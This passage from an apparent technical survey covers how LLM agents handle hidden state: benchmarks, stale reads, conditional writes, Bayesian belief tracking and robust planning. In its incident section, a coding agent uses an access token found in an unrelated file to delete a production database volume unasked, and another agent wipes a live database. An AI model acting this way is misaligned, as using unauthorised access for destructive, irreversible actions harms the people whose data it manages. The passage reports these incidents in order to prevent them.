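- the reply covers the whole class, with no further pages and no filter that hides items,
- the account has permission to see every item, and
- nobody has added an item since the read.

If a tool returns at most 50 orders at a time and the agent receives exactly 50, the list may be incomplete. A total count or a "no more pages" marker in the reply would show whether it is. Orders missing because the agent lacks permission to see them are harder to detect. To rule them out, the agent needs a count from an account with broader access. Without that count, it has to allow for more orders.

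Searching a class again has no value once it is closed, but while it is open, reading one more page may be the easiest way to prevent a mistake. Suppose an agent is about to assign a laptop on the system where a workflow lowers the clearance of anyone with more than three assets. If the first page shows two of the user's assets and the second would show a third, an agent that skips the second page will assign a fourth asset and lower the user's clearance by a level.

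### ComplexMCP: agents that assume a clean start

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on *ComplexMCP*, a benchmark of 315 tools in which the starting state matters. About half the tools belong to seven simulated applications with persistent state, including a shop, a messaging service, a flight booking service and a stock trading service. The rest are independent functions such as unit conversion. A random seed sets the starting data and the errors that some calls return. An agent therefore can't assume that a particular user or permission exists, but a tester can still repeat a run exactly.

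The 47 hand-written tasks don't name any tools, and the longest take more than 60 calls. A program compares the final state with the correct one. A task counts as a success only if the agent made every required change and no unwanted ones. Three volunteers with experience of LLM agents did the same tasks by calling the same tools from a command line, with one attempt each.

| | Tasks fully correct | Required changes made | Unwanted changes per 100 required |
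|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteers | 93.6% | 97.7% | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.3% | 85.8% | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.7% | 81.2% | 7.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 42.6% | 72.1% | 10.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.8% | 75.5% | 7.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.7% | 76.5% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 19.1% | 24.6% | 1.4 |

All of these models date from 2025, so current ones would probably score higher. GPT-5.1 made few unwanted changes mainly because it did little. It averaged 2.6 valid calls per task, compared with 10.1 for the volunteers, and often gave up after an error.

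Li, Yang and colleagues found that what they call "clean-slate" bias was the most common and most difficult failure in the recorded runs. The agents assumed that the environment started empty or in its default state, and didn't check. In one example, the shopping cart already contained a banana from an earlier session. The agent could have found it with one call to view the cart, but it just added the item the user wanted and checked out, so the user paid for both.

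Gemini 3 Flash averaged 10.2 valid calls, about as many as the volunteers, but made more than five times as many unwanted changes, so the agents' problem was not too few calls overall. The table can't show how much of this comes from clean-slate bias, since an agent can also make an unwanted change by misreading state it did check. Running the same task once with an empty cart and once with a full one would separate these two causes.

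An agent also has to know that a tool for checking the state exists. When Gemini 3 Flash had to search for its tools instead of having all of them in its prompt, its success rate fell from 55% to 37%. Li, Yang and colleagues think the search missed tools for intermediate steps that the task didn't mention. Tools for checking the state are easy to miss in this way because users' requests rarely refer to them.

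### The PocketOS deletion, April 2026

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April, according to its founder's post on X (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), a coding agent ran into a credential mismatch while working in the company's staging environment, a separate set-up for trying out changes. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume, which held the production database, with a single API request.

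When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would be "scoped to staging only", and that it hadn't checked whether other environments used the same volume ID or read Railway's documentation on the subject. This answer is the evidence for what the agent assumed, but the agent composed it after the deletion, so it is not a record of what the agent predicted before the call. It does fit the facts that Railway confirmed. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, that the agent deleted a production volume and that nobody had told it to delete a database.

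Looking up the volume ID to see which environment the volume served would have corrected this guess. The people involved also didn't know that the agent had access to the production environment. Crane had created the token for managing web domains and didn't know that it could delete volumes.

A hidden rule made the mistake worse. Railway kept a volume deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours, but its API deleted the volume immediately. The agent's answer doesn't show whether it expected a grace period. The API documentation did describe the deletion as permanent, as a Railway employee pointed out in *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a different deletion on 13 April.

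Accounts of the incident conflict on the tokens and the lost data. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted to particular operations or environments. According to Abdelwahab, Railway did offer tokens limited to a single project or environment, but this option wasn't obvious when creating a token, and the one involved had access to the whole account. About 30 hours after the deletion, Crane reported that three months of data were missing. Abdelwahab later reported that Railway had recovered all of it, so press stories based only on Crane's post overstate the final loss.

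### The shadow database, July 2026

In July, an agent destroyed a live database with a command that looks like a check. The command, "migrate diff", is part of Prisma, a tool for managing the structure of a database, and it compares two versions of that structure. It may need a disposable "shadow" database in which to replay the recorded changes, or migrations. Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog, that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation.

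According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), a Claude Opus 5 agent ran this command on 28 July while repairing the database structure of a developer's personal project. The developer had given the agent access to the live database, and the agent entered that database's address as the shadow database's address. Prisma dropped all 22 tables. The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) lists user accounts, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools among the losses. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

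Madden describes the tables as empty, while the AI Incident Database describes them as dropped. Both can be true, because Prisma drops the tables and then recreates those that appear in the migrations. Antipov reports that two tables disappeared altogether because the project's migrations were out of date. One account listed by the AI Incident Database dates the incident to early August, but this must be wrong because Antipov's report appeared on 30 July.

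The agent's assumption is less clear than in the PocketOS case. According to Antipov's headline, the agent mistook the live environment for a test one, but in its quoted message it admits only that it destroyed the database. It may have thought the address led to a disposable database. Comparing the address with the live database's, or counting the rows in a few tables, would have corrected that. Or it may have known the address was the live one but not that the command wipes whatever database it receives, in which case it needed the documentation. Prisma's documentation warns against using the same address for the main and shadow databases, so reading it would have helped in either case.

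People make this mistake too. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a post on Railway's support forum, azarapersi reports losing every table in a production database by running the same command with the same wrong address, and doesn't mention an AI agent. The word "diff" suggests a comparison that changes nothing, so the command is easy to misjudge. The value-of-information calculation assumes that a read can at worst waste a little time, so an agent should confirm that a call is read-only before using it as a check.

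### When a check goes stale

An agent that checks the state can still act on old information, because someone may change the state after the agent reads it. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. LLM agents are especially vulnerable to it. *CoAgent (2026)* points out that a value stays unchanged in the agent's context once read, and the agent keeps treating it as current even after another user has replaced it.

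In the purge example, suppose the setting names the test copy when the agent reads it, but with probability s someone switches it to the live database before the purge runs. The expected value of reading first becomes

0.95 × (10(1 − s) − 1,000s) − 1 = 8.5 − 959.5s

which falls to zero when s is about 0.9%. So even a small chance of a change in between can make the check worthless.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for this pattern in 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks from an existing benchmark. In 56 of them, a later call relied on the state staying as an earlier call had read it. They identified these cases by hand and did not measure how often the state changes between such calls in real use. With GPT-4o as the agent, the average gap between a read and the call that depended on it was 1.70 seconds in the messaging tasks. Fusing the two calls into one tool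 cut the gap to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer had to run between them. If changes arrive at a steady rate, this lowers s by a factor of about 24. But fusing works only where ordinary code can interpret the result of the read. Rewriting the users' requests to discourage such sequences only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.

Web pages can change even when no other user is involved. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an advertisement on the Forbes home page that loads after the agent has looked at the page and covers the spot the agent is about to click. A price can also change while the "buy" button stays in place, or a one-time code can expire. The paper tests ten open-source browser agents and finds that the problem is widespread. Browsers have no command to freeze a page while the agent plans, so the paper's remedy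 is to record changes to the page during planning and cancel the action if any of them could affect it. This shortens the time in which a change can go unnoticed from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second.

### Version checks, conditional writes and locks

Checking the state again just before acting shortens the time in which it can change unnoticed, but doesn't eliminate it. Zheng and colleagues tested the worst case on the database system PostgreSQL by making another program change a record between the last check and the write. Checking before writing produced unsafe results in 45.5% of trials, the same as writing without a check. To prevent this, the database has to check the state as part of the write.

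A version check is the simplest way to block a write if the record has changed since the agent read it. Each record has a version number that goes up with every change, and the write succeeds only if the number is still the one the agent saw. A conditional write instead succeeds only if the specific facts the action depends on still hold. For example, an agent might want to promote a data snapshot that has passed validation. If the validation status changes to "failed", both methods block the promotion. If an audit updates a counter on the record, the version check blocks the promotion unnecessarily, but the conditional write lets it through.

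Zheng and colleagues compared the two methods on 16 such operations, along with a stricter guard that blocks a write after any change anywhere in the system. In the trials below, none of the three allowed an unsafe write.

| Guard | Harmless changes that blocked the write | Trials that ended in safe completion |
|---|---|---|
| Block after any change in the system | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version check | 80% | 38.1% |
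| Conditional write | 0% | 74.4% |

The size of the difference depends on the benchmark's mix of changes, but the ranking should hold wherever people often update records in ways that don't matter to the agent. A conditional write took 0.19 milliseconds and a version check took 0.10, but the model's reasoning takes far longer than either, so speed is not a reason to avoid conditional writes.

The version number should come from the software that runs the agent, not from the agent's own text. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes a change to the record had raised its version to the number the model made up, so the write went through. These unsafe writes occurred in 14.7% of its trials. When the software supplied the number it had recorded at the time of the read, there were no unsafe writes.

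A conditional write checks only the conditions its author listed. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that those conditions didn't cover, and the write caught none of them. Conditions that depend on other records or outside services are particularly hard to include, because the database may not be able to test them during the write.

A lock prevents the change instead of detecting it. The agent reserves the record before reading it, and no one else can change it until the agent releases it. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies (2026)* compares locks with snapshot isolation, in which each agent works from a consistent copy of the data and the system looks for conflicts when the agent writes. In 3 of 100 sessions with GPT-4o handling support tickets, snapshot isolation missed a stale read. One agent read a ticket and passed it to the next agent while another agent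 was still revising it. Because the agent that read the ticket wrote nothing, the system never checked for a conflict. A lock taken before the read avoids this, but other users who want to change the record have to wait while the model runs.

Version checks can also catch an agent that is using the wrong database. Madden describes a marker in Prisma 8 that records the version of a database's structure. A migration runs only if the marker matches the version it starts from. This would stop a migration meant for a test database from running on a live one, but only if the two databases are at different versions.

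For the purge tool, the most direct protection is a parameter for the expected target:

```
purge(expected_target = "test")
```

The server deletes the records only if the parameter matches the setting, and it prevents changes to the setting between the comparison and the deletion, so the check can't be out of date. The agent no longer needs a separate read, which raises the expected value from 8.5 to 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. The tool's author has to provide this parameter because an agent can't add it.

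## Keeping track of what may be true across many steps

Some tools have no parameter like `expected_target`, and sometimes no single read returns the fact that determines what a call will do. An agent may still pick up clues to that fact over many calls. To use them, it has to combine them into one belief and update that belief as its own actions and other users change the system.

### Updating a belief in two stages

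The update has a prediction stage after each action and a correction stage after each observation. The prediction stage uses the earlier formula for the state that an action leads to:

b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

In the correction stage, it multiplies the belief in each state by the probability of the reply in that state, then divides by the total so that the new beliefs add up to 1:

b′(s′) = Ω(o | s′) b̄(s′) / Σₓ Ω(o | x) b̄(x)

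The divisor is P(o | h, a), the probability the agent assigned to this reply before receiving it. The correction applies Bayes' theorem, and a program that carries out both stages is called a Bayesian filter.

Suppose the agent in the purge example can't read the setting but can ask for the size of the largest table in the database that the setting names. The result is over a million rows. The probability of finding a table that large is 0.9 in the live database and 0.1 in the test copy. The read changes nothing in the database, so the prediction stage leaves the belief as it was and only the correction changes it.

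| The setting names | Belief before | Probability of the reply | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the test copy | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.68 |
| the live database | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.32 |

The products add up to 0.14, so the probability that the database is live is 0.045 / 0.14, or about 0.32. The reply is nine times as likely to come from the live database as from the test copy, but the test copy started out nineteen times as likely, so it is still the more probable of the two.

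The prediction stage matters once the state can change. If the agent spends the next hour on another job, and there is a 10% chance someone switches the setting to the other database in that time, its belief in "live" changes from 0.32 to 0.32 × 0.9 + 0.68 × 0.1 = 0.36. Without new evidence, repeating this prediction would move the belief towards 0.5, as the old evidence becomes less informative.

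### What a text log and a single best guess leave out

Most LLM agents keep a running log of their actions and the replies. The log would contain the million-row reply, but not the result of multiplying 0.05 by 0.9. The LLM has to work out the belief again at every step, from text that includes statements that are no longer true. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, add that two logs can justify the same belief but differ in order and wording, and an LLM may act differently on each.

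An agent could instead write down only its best guess after each reply. In the purge example, the guess is "test copy" before and after the row count, so the agent's notes don't record the rise in risk from 0.05 to 0.32. The guess would also be "test copy" if the risk were only 0.05%, which is low enough to purge at once under the payoffs used earlier.

The loss grows as clues add up. Suppose the agent next finds a record created today. The probability of finding one is 0.95 in the live database and 0.2 in the test copy, regardless of the number of rows. Together, the two clues raise the probability of "live" to 0.69. But if the agent kept only its best guess after the first clue and weighs the second against the original 0.05, it gets 0.20. It will then continue to believe it is using the test copy, although both clues together favor the live database.

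### Letting an agent query a belief

In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do better when they can consult a belief. With their full system, an agent can ask about the present, such as where an egg may be, and get back the possible places with their probabilities (a belief query). It can also ask about an action it is considering (a simulation query).

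Some agents keep their estimate of the current state separate from the simulator because a simulator shows uncertainty about the present only indirectly, through differences between the futures it predicts. If there is a 5% chance that the agent is connected to the live database rather than a test copy, and the simulator samples twenty futures, there is a 36% chance that all of them show the test copy. When the futures do differ, the agent can't tell whether hidden state or chance caused the difference.

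The tests used the text games ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, described earlier, and BabyAI, a text environment in which the agent moves through a grid and sees only the cells in its field of view. In ALFWorld, the agent has to find household objects and sees what is in a drawer or cabinet only when it gets there. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each tested with two styles of prompt. Every model ran with belief queries, with simulation queries, with both, and with neither. The simulation checked only whether an action was possible and did not predict its effects. Queries did not count towards the step limit.

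In ALFWorld, the belief starts spread evenly over all the places where the game can put the object. With seven possible cabinets, each has probability 1/7. When the agent opens one and doesn't find the object, that cabinet's probability drops to 0 and the other six rise to 1/6 each.

Agents with both kinds of query did better than unaided agents in every comparison, and generally better than agents with only one kind. The gain depended on how hard the task was for the model. Sonnet 4.6 solved most ALFWorld and ScienceWorld tasks without help, and the queries saved it only a few steps. On BabyAI, which it had not mastered, belief queries made it faster and more successful. Simulation queries made little difference to Sonnet there, probably because it rarely tried impossible actions.

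Part of the benefit could come from memory, since the system also records what the agent has seen. To check this, Kumar and colleagues gave Llama and Qwen a version with the same record but no probabilities for unseen objects. For such an object, this version reported only that the agent had not observed it yet. The agents did consistently better with the full version, which included the probabilities, in both ALFWorld and ScienceWorld.

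However, the belief also contains knowledge of the game that the memory lacks. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to heat an egg that was in the garbage can. With simulation alone, Sonnet used up its steps searching many places, including some where the game never puts eggs. The belief query listed only places where an egg could be, so Sonnet reached the garbage can in time. That gain came more from a correct list of starting places than from tracking evidence.

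Kumar and colleagues tested whether giving agents probabilities helps more than giving them only a list of possibilities. They changed ALFWorld so that objects were much more likely to be in some places than in others. One group of agents saw the possible places with their probabilities, and another saw the same places in random order without numbers. Both groups solved about as many tasks, but the group with probabilities solved them in fewer steps. This makes sense because, with ten possible places and the distribution used (Zipf with exponent 1.25), an agent that searches from most to least likely needs 2.9 searches on average, compared with 5.5 in random order.

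The main limitation is that Kumar and colleagues wrote the beliefs by hand for each benchmark. They specified the possible states, the starting probabilities and the update rules, using what they knew about how each game places its objects. The results show that an accurate belief helps an agent, especially on tasks that are hard for it, but the paper doesn't explain how to obtain one for a company's software, where nobody has a full list of the hidden rules.

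### The Belief-State Engine: leaving the arithmetic to a filter

Chattopadhayay and Halder divide the work between a Bayesian filter and an LLM. The filter stores a probability for every possible state and updates it after each action and reply. The LLM receives a list of the states with their current probabilities and a fixed description of the actions and rewards, but not the log of past actions and replies. It then picks the next action. Two logs that lead to the same probabilities produce the same prompt, so differences in their wording or order can't affect the LLM's choice. The LLM can still pick a bad action when the probabilities are correct.

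One test of the engine used GPT-4o on the Tiger problem, a standard exercise in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. The reward is 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening, which indicates the correct side 85% of the time. After one reading, opening the door that seems safe has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. A second reading that agrees raises the probability that this door is safe to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.97 and the expected value to 6.7, so listening again is worth the penalty.

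| Agent | Right door | Average extra listens | Average discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the latest reading | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.0 |
| Writes its own belief in words | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.0 |
| Belief-State Engine | 38 of 40 | 1.45 | 3.1 |

The agent that described its belief in words opened a door on its first turn, just like the agent with no belief at all, while the agent with numerical probabilities usually listened again. The size of the gain is uncertain because, in a separate run with the same settings, the engine's agent succeeded in only 21 of 25 episodes (84%), about what opening a door at once would give.

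The other test was a simulated attack on a network of six machines, each either vulnerable or secure, which gives 64 possible states. The agent that wrote its belief in words had the highest average return there, but the differences were within the noise. Only the Tiger results support a gain in return, although the paper's abstract reports gains in both environments. The abstract also reports a comparison with six other agents, but Chattopadhayay and Halder ran only two of them. Neither environment really tests the prediction stage, because listening doesn't move the tiger and the simulated network never changes state.

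A filter like this needs T and Ω for every tool. The outcome tables described earlier contain this information for one call at a time, so a developer who has written them for the few tools that matter already has much of it. The number of states is a bigger obstacle, since 20 yes/no conditions give over a million combinations. A particle filter avoids tracking every possible state by tracking a sample of them, but it can miss rare ones.

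### Beliefs that an LLM writes or scores

Three other systems need no T or Ω, because an LLM judges what each reply implies. In *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025), the agent describes what it knows in a short text that replaces the log. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of separate claims, each with a label from "confirmed" through "probable" and "doubtful" to "unknown". *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BeliefMem, a store that lasts from one task to the next and can hold several competing conclusions about the same fact.

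| | ABBEL | Agent-BRACE | BeliefMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | one text in plain language | claims with seven levels of certainty | several candidate conclusions per fact, each with a score |
| How it updates | the LLM rewrites the text after every step | a trained model rewrites the list after every step | a formula raises the scores of supported conclusions and cuts contradicted ones to 0.25 |
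| Measured result | 9.0 wrong guesses instead of 9.7 in a code-guessing game, with 60% less context | success of 72.8% instead of 58.3% with one small model, 79.3% instead of 74.0% with another | ALFWorld success of 59.9% instead of 54.0% |

ABBEL mainly saves memory. The table compares it with an agent that Lidayan and colleagues trained on the full log. ABBEL matched that agent only when they rewarded the model for correct belief texts as well as task success. When they rewarded task success alone, it made 10.8 wrong guesses. In a programming task where the agent had to question a user, ABBEL used 57% less context than the agent with the full log, but its code passed 47.9% of tests, compared with 51.9%.

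The Agent-BRACE figures are averages over three text games, and the baseline is the same models trained to act directly. On one of the games, a cooking task, the larger model did worse with Agent-BRACE, succeeding 69.0% of the time compared with 75.5% for the baseline. Singh and colleagues also tested a simpler version with only two labels, "confirmed" and "unknown", which lowered average success by 4.5 points for the smaller model and 14 for the larger. With a plain summary and no labels, average success fell to 39.4% and 45.3%, but comparing this with the full method overstates the effect of labels, because the model writing the summaries was also untrained. An untrained model with labels reached 51.3% and 56.7%, so the labels seem to add about 12 points and the training over 20.

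Suppose a service times out several times because an agent has hit a temporary limit on requests. If the agent records only that the service has failed, it will avoid the service and never find out about the limit. BeliefMem keeps both explanations and shows them to the agent. When new evidence of strength Δ supports an explanation with score p, the score becomes 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), up to a maximum of 0.99. For example, evidence of strength 0.5 raises a score of 0.7 to 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

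Liao and colleagues say that these scores are not calibrated probabilities and need not add up to 1. The 54.0% in the table is for the best competing memory system, which keeps no alternative conclusions. A version of BeliefMem that also stored only single conclusions reached just 28.7%, so something besides the missing alternatives must have made it so weak.

### How a belief goes wrong

Overconfidence often comes from counting the same evidence twice. If the agent in the purge example asks for the row count again and treats the answer as a new clue, its belief in "live" rises from 0.32 to 0.81, although it has learned nothing. BeliefMem's formula has the same weakness, since three timeouts within a minute each raise the score even if they share one cause.

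Comparing stated probabilities with what turned out to be true over many runs can reveal overconfidence. Singh and colleagues did this for Agent-BRACE's labels and found that the Brier score improved from 0.40 to 0.28 over an episode. That is still worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would give, although they describe it as well below that level. The scoring may be part of the problem, because it counts the label "unknown" as a probability of 0, which gives an "unknown" about a true claim the worst possible score.

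An agent can also rule out the true state too early. Once a state has probability 0, no evidence can bring it back, because the correction stage only multiplies existing probabilities. In tests of ABBEL, models wrongly assumed that a secret code had no repeated digits and kept that assumption until a reply contradicted it. An agent can still recover if every state keeps a small minimum probability, as BeliefMem's cap of 0.99 is meant to ensure. When Liao and colleagues planted false conclusions in BeliefMem's store, it corrected nearly twice as many of them as a store with single conclusions.

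An agent that has dropped a possibility often keeps acting without making progress. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call this belief trapping in *Beyond Memory* and describe a system that checks for it. Over the last few steps, the system measures the share of open questions that are still open (P), the share of steps without progress (S) and how often the same state recurs (R). It then computes a health score of 1 − P × max(S, R). If every question is still open and four of the last five steps made no progress, the score is at most 0.2. When the score falls too low, the system rules out the repeated action or requires new evidence. With three LLMs, the system beat the strongest competing method on all four benchmarks, though these gains come from the whole system, not just this check.

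The hardest error to notice is a list of states that omits the true one. Suppose the purge setting names an archive unknown to the agent, and the row count comes back as zero. If that reply has probability 0.001 in both the live database and the test copy, the correction leaves the belief at 0.05 and 0.95, which looks normal. The only warning is the correction's divisor of 0.001, which shows that the reply was very unlikely under every state on the list. Chattopadhayay and Halder's filter flags replies with probability 0 for this reason, but a developer should log very small values too.

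Adding a state for "something else" also helps. If that state starts with probability 0.02, taken from the test copy, and would produce an empty reply half the time, the empty reply raises its probability to 0.91. The ALFWorld belief has no such state, so if an object were somewhere off the list, the belief would end up assigning probability 1 to the last unsearched place.

Some omissions never show up in the replies. For example, the reply is the same whether the purge tool's invoice rule is on or off, so it can't reveal that the rule was left out.

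### Relying on the history alone

A strong model may do well enough with just the log, without this extra work. Sonnet 4.6's results on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld suggest this, as do Lidayan and colleagues' tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 on five tasks, including word games and customer service. The models usually did worse when a belief text replaced the log, by up to 17% for Gemini, 58% for R1 and 50% for V3. With the full log, they could notice a mistake earlier and work out the right answer again from the original replies. They also often began their reasoning by describing what was known so far, which is a kind of belief text they wrote without being asked.

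These results are evidence against discarding the log, but they give no reason to avoid adding a belief to it. In the tasks where losing the log hurt most, models that had both the log and the belief text generally did better than models with only the belief text.

The best evidence against relying on the log comes from *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026). The researchers had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play simple games repeatedly against an opponent whose strategy the models had to infer. The prompt always contained the complete history. The researchers estimated the models' beliefs from their internal activations and compared each change in belief with the correct Bayesian update. The correlation between them fell to less than half its initial value by round 10, and the models reacted too little to new evidence. Moves in the middle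 of the history were harder to recover from the activations than the first and latest moves. The histories were short, so a long context can't explain the decline. But the models are small by current standards, and a frontier model's updates may stay accurate for longer.

When Gao and colleagues tested their system on hidden business rules, its performance fell far less without its record of the current state than without the rules. This is one small piece of direct evidence, but it suggests that a developer with a strong model could keep the log, supply the rules first, and track an explicit belief only about the few conditions that make a call dangerous.

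Better tracking also can't help an agent that doesn't act on its beliefs. Sobotka and colleagues report that in about 95% of games, a model would have earned more by playing the best response to the belief in its own activations. Stating that belief in the prompt changed the models' moves but did not reliably improve their results. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with gpt-oss-20b in a maze where nothing was hidden. The paper describes three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it.

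## Choosing actions when the outcome is still uncertain

An agent that has read what it can and updated its belief may still not know what its next call will do. It then needs a plan that accounts for several possible states.

### Conformant, contingent and expected-value plans

A conformant plan is a fixed sequence of calls that reaches the goal in every state the environment could be in, without using any observations. A contingent plan branches, so later calls depend on what earlier ones return. An expected-value plan may fail in some states but gives the best result on average. The table shows one of each for the purge example, assuming the agent is allowed to change the setting.

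| Plan | Calls |
|---|---|
| Conformant | set `purge_target` to "test", then purge |
| Contingent | read `purge_target`; if it is "test", purge; if it is "live", set it to "test", purge, and set it back |
| Expected-value | purge at once if the risk of deleting live records is low enough |

The conformant plan doesn't require reading the setting, but it overwrites the old value, so another program that relied on "live" would start using the test copy. Under the contingent plan, the agent can restore the old value because it has read it. If the agent may not change the setting, no conformant plan exists, and an agent following the contingent plan has to stop and report when it finds "live". With the payoffs used earlier (a gain of 10, a loss of 1,000 and a penalty of 1 for reading), purging immediately has a higher expected payoff than reading first only when the risk is below 0.1%.

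Finding such plans is hard in general. Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, proved that deciding whether any contingent plan guarantees success is 2-EXP-complete when part of the state is hidden. In the worst case, the time needed grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the problem's description. At n = 5 that is already over four billion. If the agent sees the whole state, the problem is EXP-hard, so the time still grows at least exponentially. Conformant planning is EXPSPACE-hard, so the memory needed grows at least exponentially. When the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can find the plan with the best expected value in every case. But these are worst cases, and an agent with three hidden conditions and five possible calls can compare all its options.

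### Plans that work under most candidate models

An agent may know the current state and still lack a complete description of its tools. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, let the author of a description mark some preconditions and effects as "possible" and give each one a probability. Each combination of real and unreal features makes one complete candidate model, so K uncertain features give 2ᴷ models. The robustness of a plan π is the total probability of the candidate models Dᵢ in which it reaches the goal:

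R(π) = Σ P(Dᵢ), over all Dᵢ in which π succeeds

Suppose an agent has to close a support ticket that has no resolution note, no assignee and no manager's approval. The tool's description doesn't say which of these the company requires. The agent estimates a probability of 0.8 that the note is required, 0.6 for the assignee and 0.1 for the approval, and treats the three requirements as independent. The first row of the table, where all three are required, then has probability 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.048.

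| Note required | Assignee required | Approval required | Probability | Close at once | Add note, close | Add note, assign, close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.048 | fails | fails | fails |
| yes | yes | no | 0.432 | fails | fails | works |
| yes | no | yes | 0.032 | fails | fails | fails |
| yes | no | no | 0.288 | fails | works | works |
| no | yes | yes | 0.012 | fails | fails | fails |
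| no | yes | no | 0.108 | fails | fails | works |
| no | no | yes | 0.008 | fails | fails | fails |
| no | no | no | 0.072 | works | works | works |
| **Robustness** | | | | **0.072** | **0.36** | **0.90** |

Requesting approval as well would raise the robustness to 1 but take up a manager's time. If a failed attempt to close the ticket changes nothing, a contingent plan is better than a fixed sequence. The agent tries to close the ticket without approval and requests approval only if it gets an error.

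Repeating the same call doesn't make a plan more robust if the hidden state makes every attempt fail, as with a purge of the wrong database. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a robot whose gripper may be unable to lift heavy balls. Adding a different route to the goal does make the plan more robust. In a 2013 version of the paper, Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do tested a delivery problem in which each manufacturer's robots have a 0.7 probability of being unable to load heavy containers, independently of other manufacturers' robots. Using robots from k manufacturers gives a robustness of 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 0.3 for one manufacturer, 0.51 for two and 0.83 for five.

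More robust plans took longer to find and carry out. With five manufacturers available, the planner took 246 seconds to find a 48-action plan for a target robustness of 0.3, and 551 seconds to find a 66-action plan for a target of 0.4. The second plan used robots from all five manufacturers, although two would have been enough.

Calculating robustness exactly is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula. With ten uncertain features, a program can check all 1,024 models, but with thirty there are over a billion. *A Heuristic Approach to Planning with Incomplete STRIPS Action Models* (Nguyen and Kambhampati, 2014) therefore estimates lower and upper bounds on robustness and uses them to guide a planner called PISA. PISA beat a leading planner on both plan quality and speed in most test domains. *Robust planning with incomplete domain models* (Nguyen, Sreedharan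 and Kambhampati, 2017) extends PISA to also use records of past successful plans, which reduces the work of describing the actions. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) applies the same measure of robustness to a weighted set of candidate models that it generates.

The method has two weaknesses for tool calls. It assumes that the uncertain features are independent, but a company that requires a manager's approval probably also requires a note. Its robustness measure also counts all failures equally, however harmful they are. Purging at once has a robustness of 0.95 for the goal of cleaning the test copy, but its expected value was −40.5. For calls that can do harm, the agent has to weight each candidate model by the value of the outcome as well as by whether the plan succeeds.

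### Lookahead with a simulator

An LLM agent rarely has a list of candidate models, but it may have a simulator. It can then choose its next call by lookahead:

1. Propose several candidate calls.
2. Simulate each one.
3. Score the predicted results.
4. Execute the call with the best score.
5. Repeat from the real observation.

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents WebDreamer, an early web agent system that simulates the effects of possible actions before choosing one. An LLM proposes actions and discards irrelevant ones. For each remaining action, it briefly describes how the page would change, then rates the result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The system averages these ratings over several simulations.

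Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with an agent that doesn't look ahead and with one that explores by executing actions and backtracking. To backtrack, this second agent resets the website and repeats its earlier actions, which is possible only in a sandbox. All three used GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| | VisualWebArena (sandbox, 233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (real websites, 100 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (real websites, 104 tasks) |
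|---|---|---|---|
| No lookahead | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| WebDreamer | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Real execution with backtracking | 26.2% | – | – |

The gain on Mind2Web-Live is only five tasks, but the other two benchmarks also show gains. In the sandbox, WebDreamer took about three minutes per task on shopping and classified-ad sites and four on a forum, while backtracking took 12 to 16 minutes. When Gu and colleagues removed the simulation and had the LLM score the candidate actions directly, most of the improvement disappeared, so the predictions contributed to it.

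WebDreamer's scores would be unsafe for the purge tool. If 19 out of 20 simulations clean the test copy and one deletes live records, purging scores 0.95. Reading the setting first scores 0.5, for being "on track", because it leaves the task unfinished. The system would choose to purge, even though purging has an expected value of −40.5 and reading first has one of 8.5. A scoring scale for such tools needs large negative values for harm.

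### How errors compound

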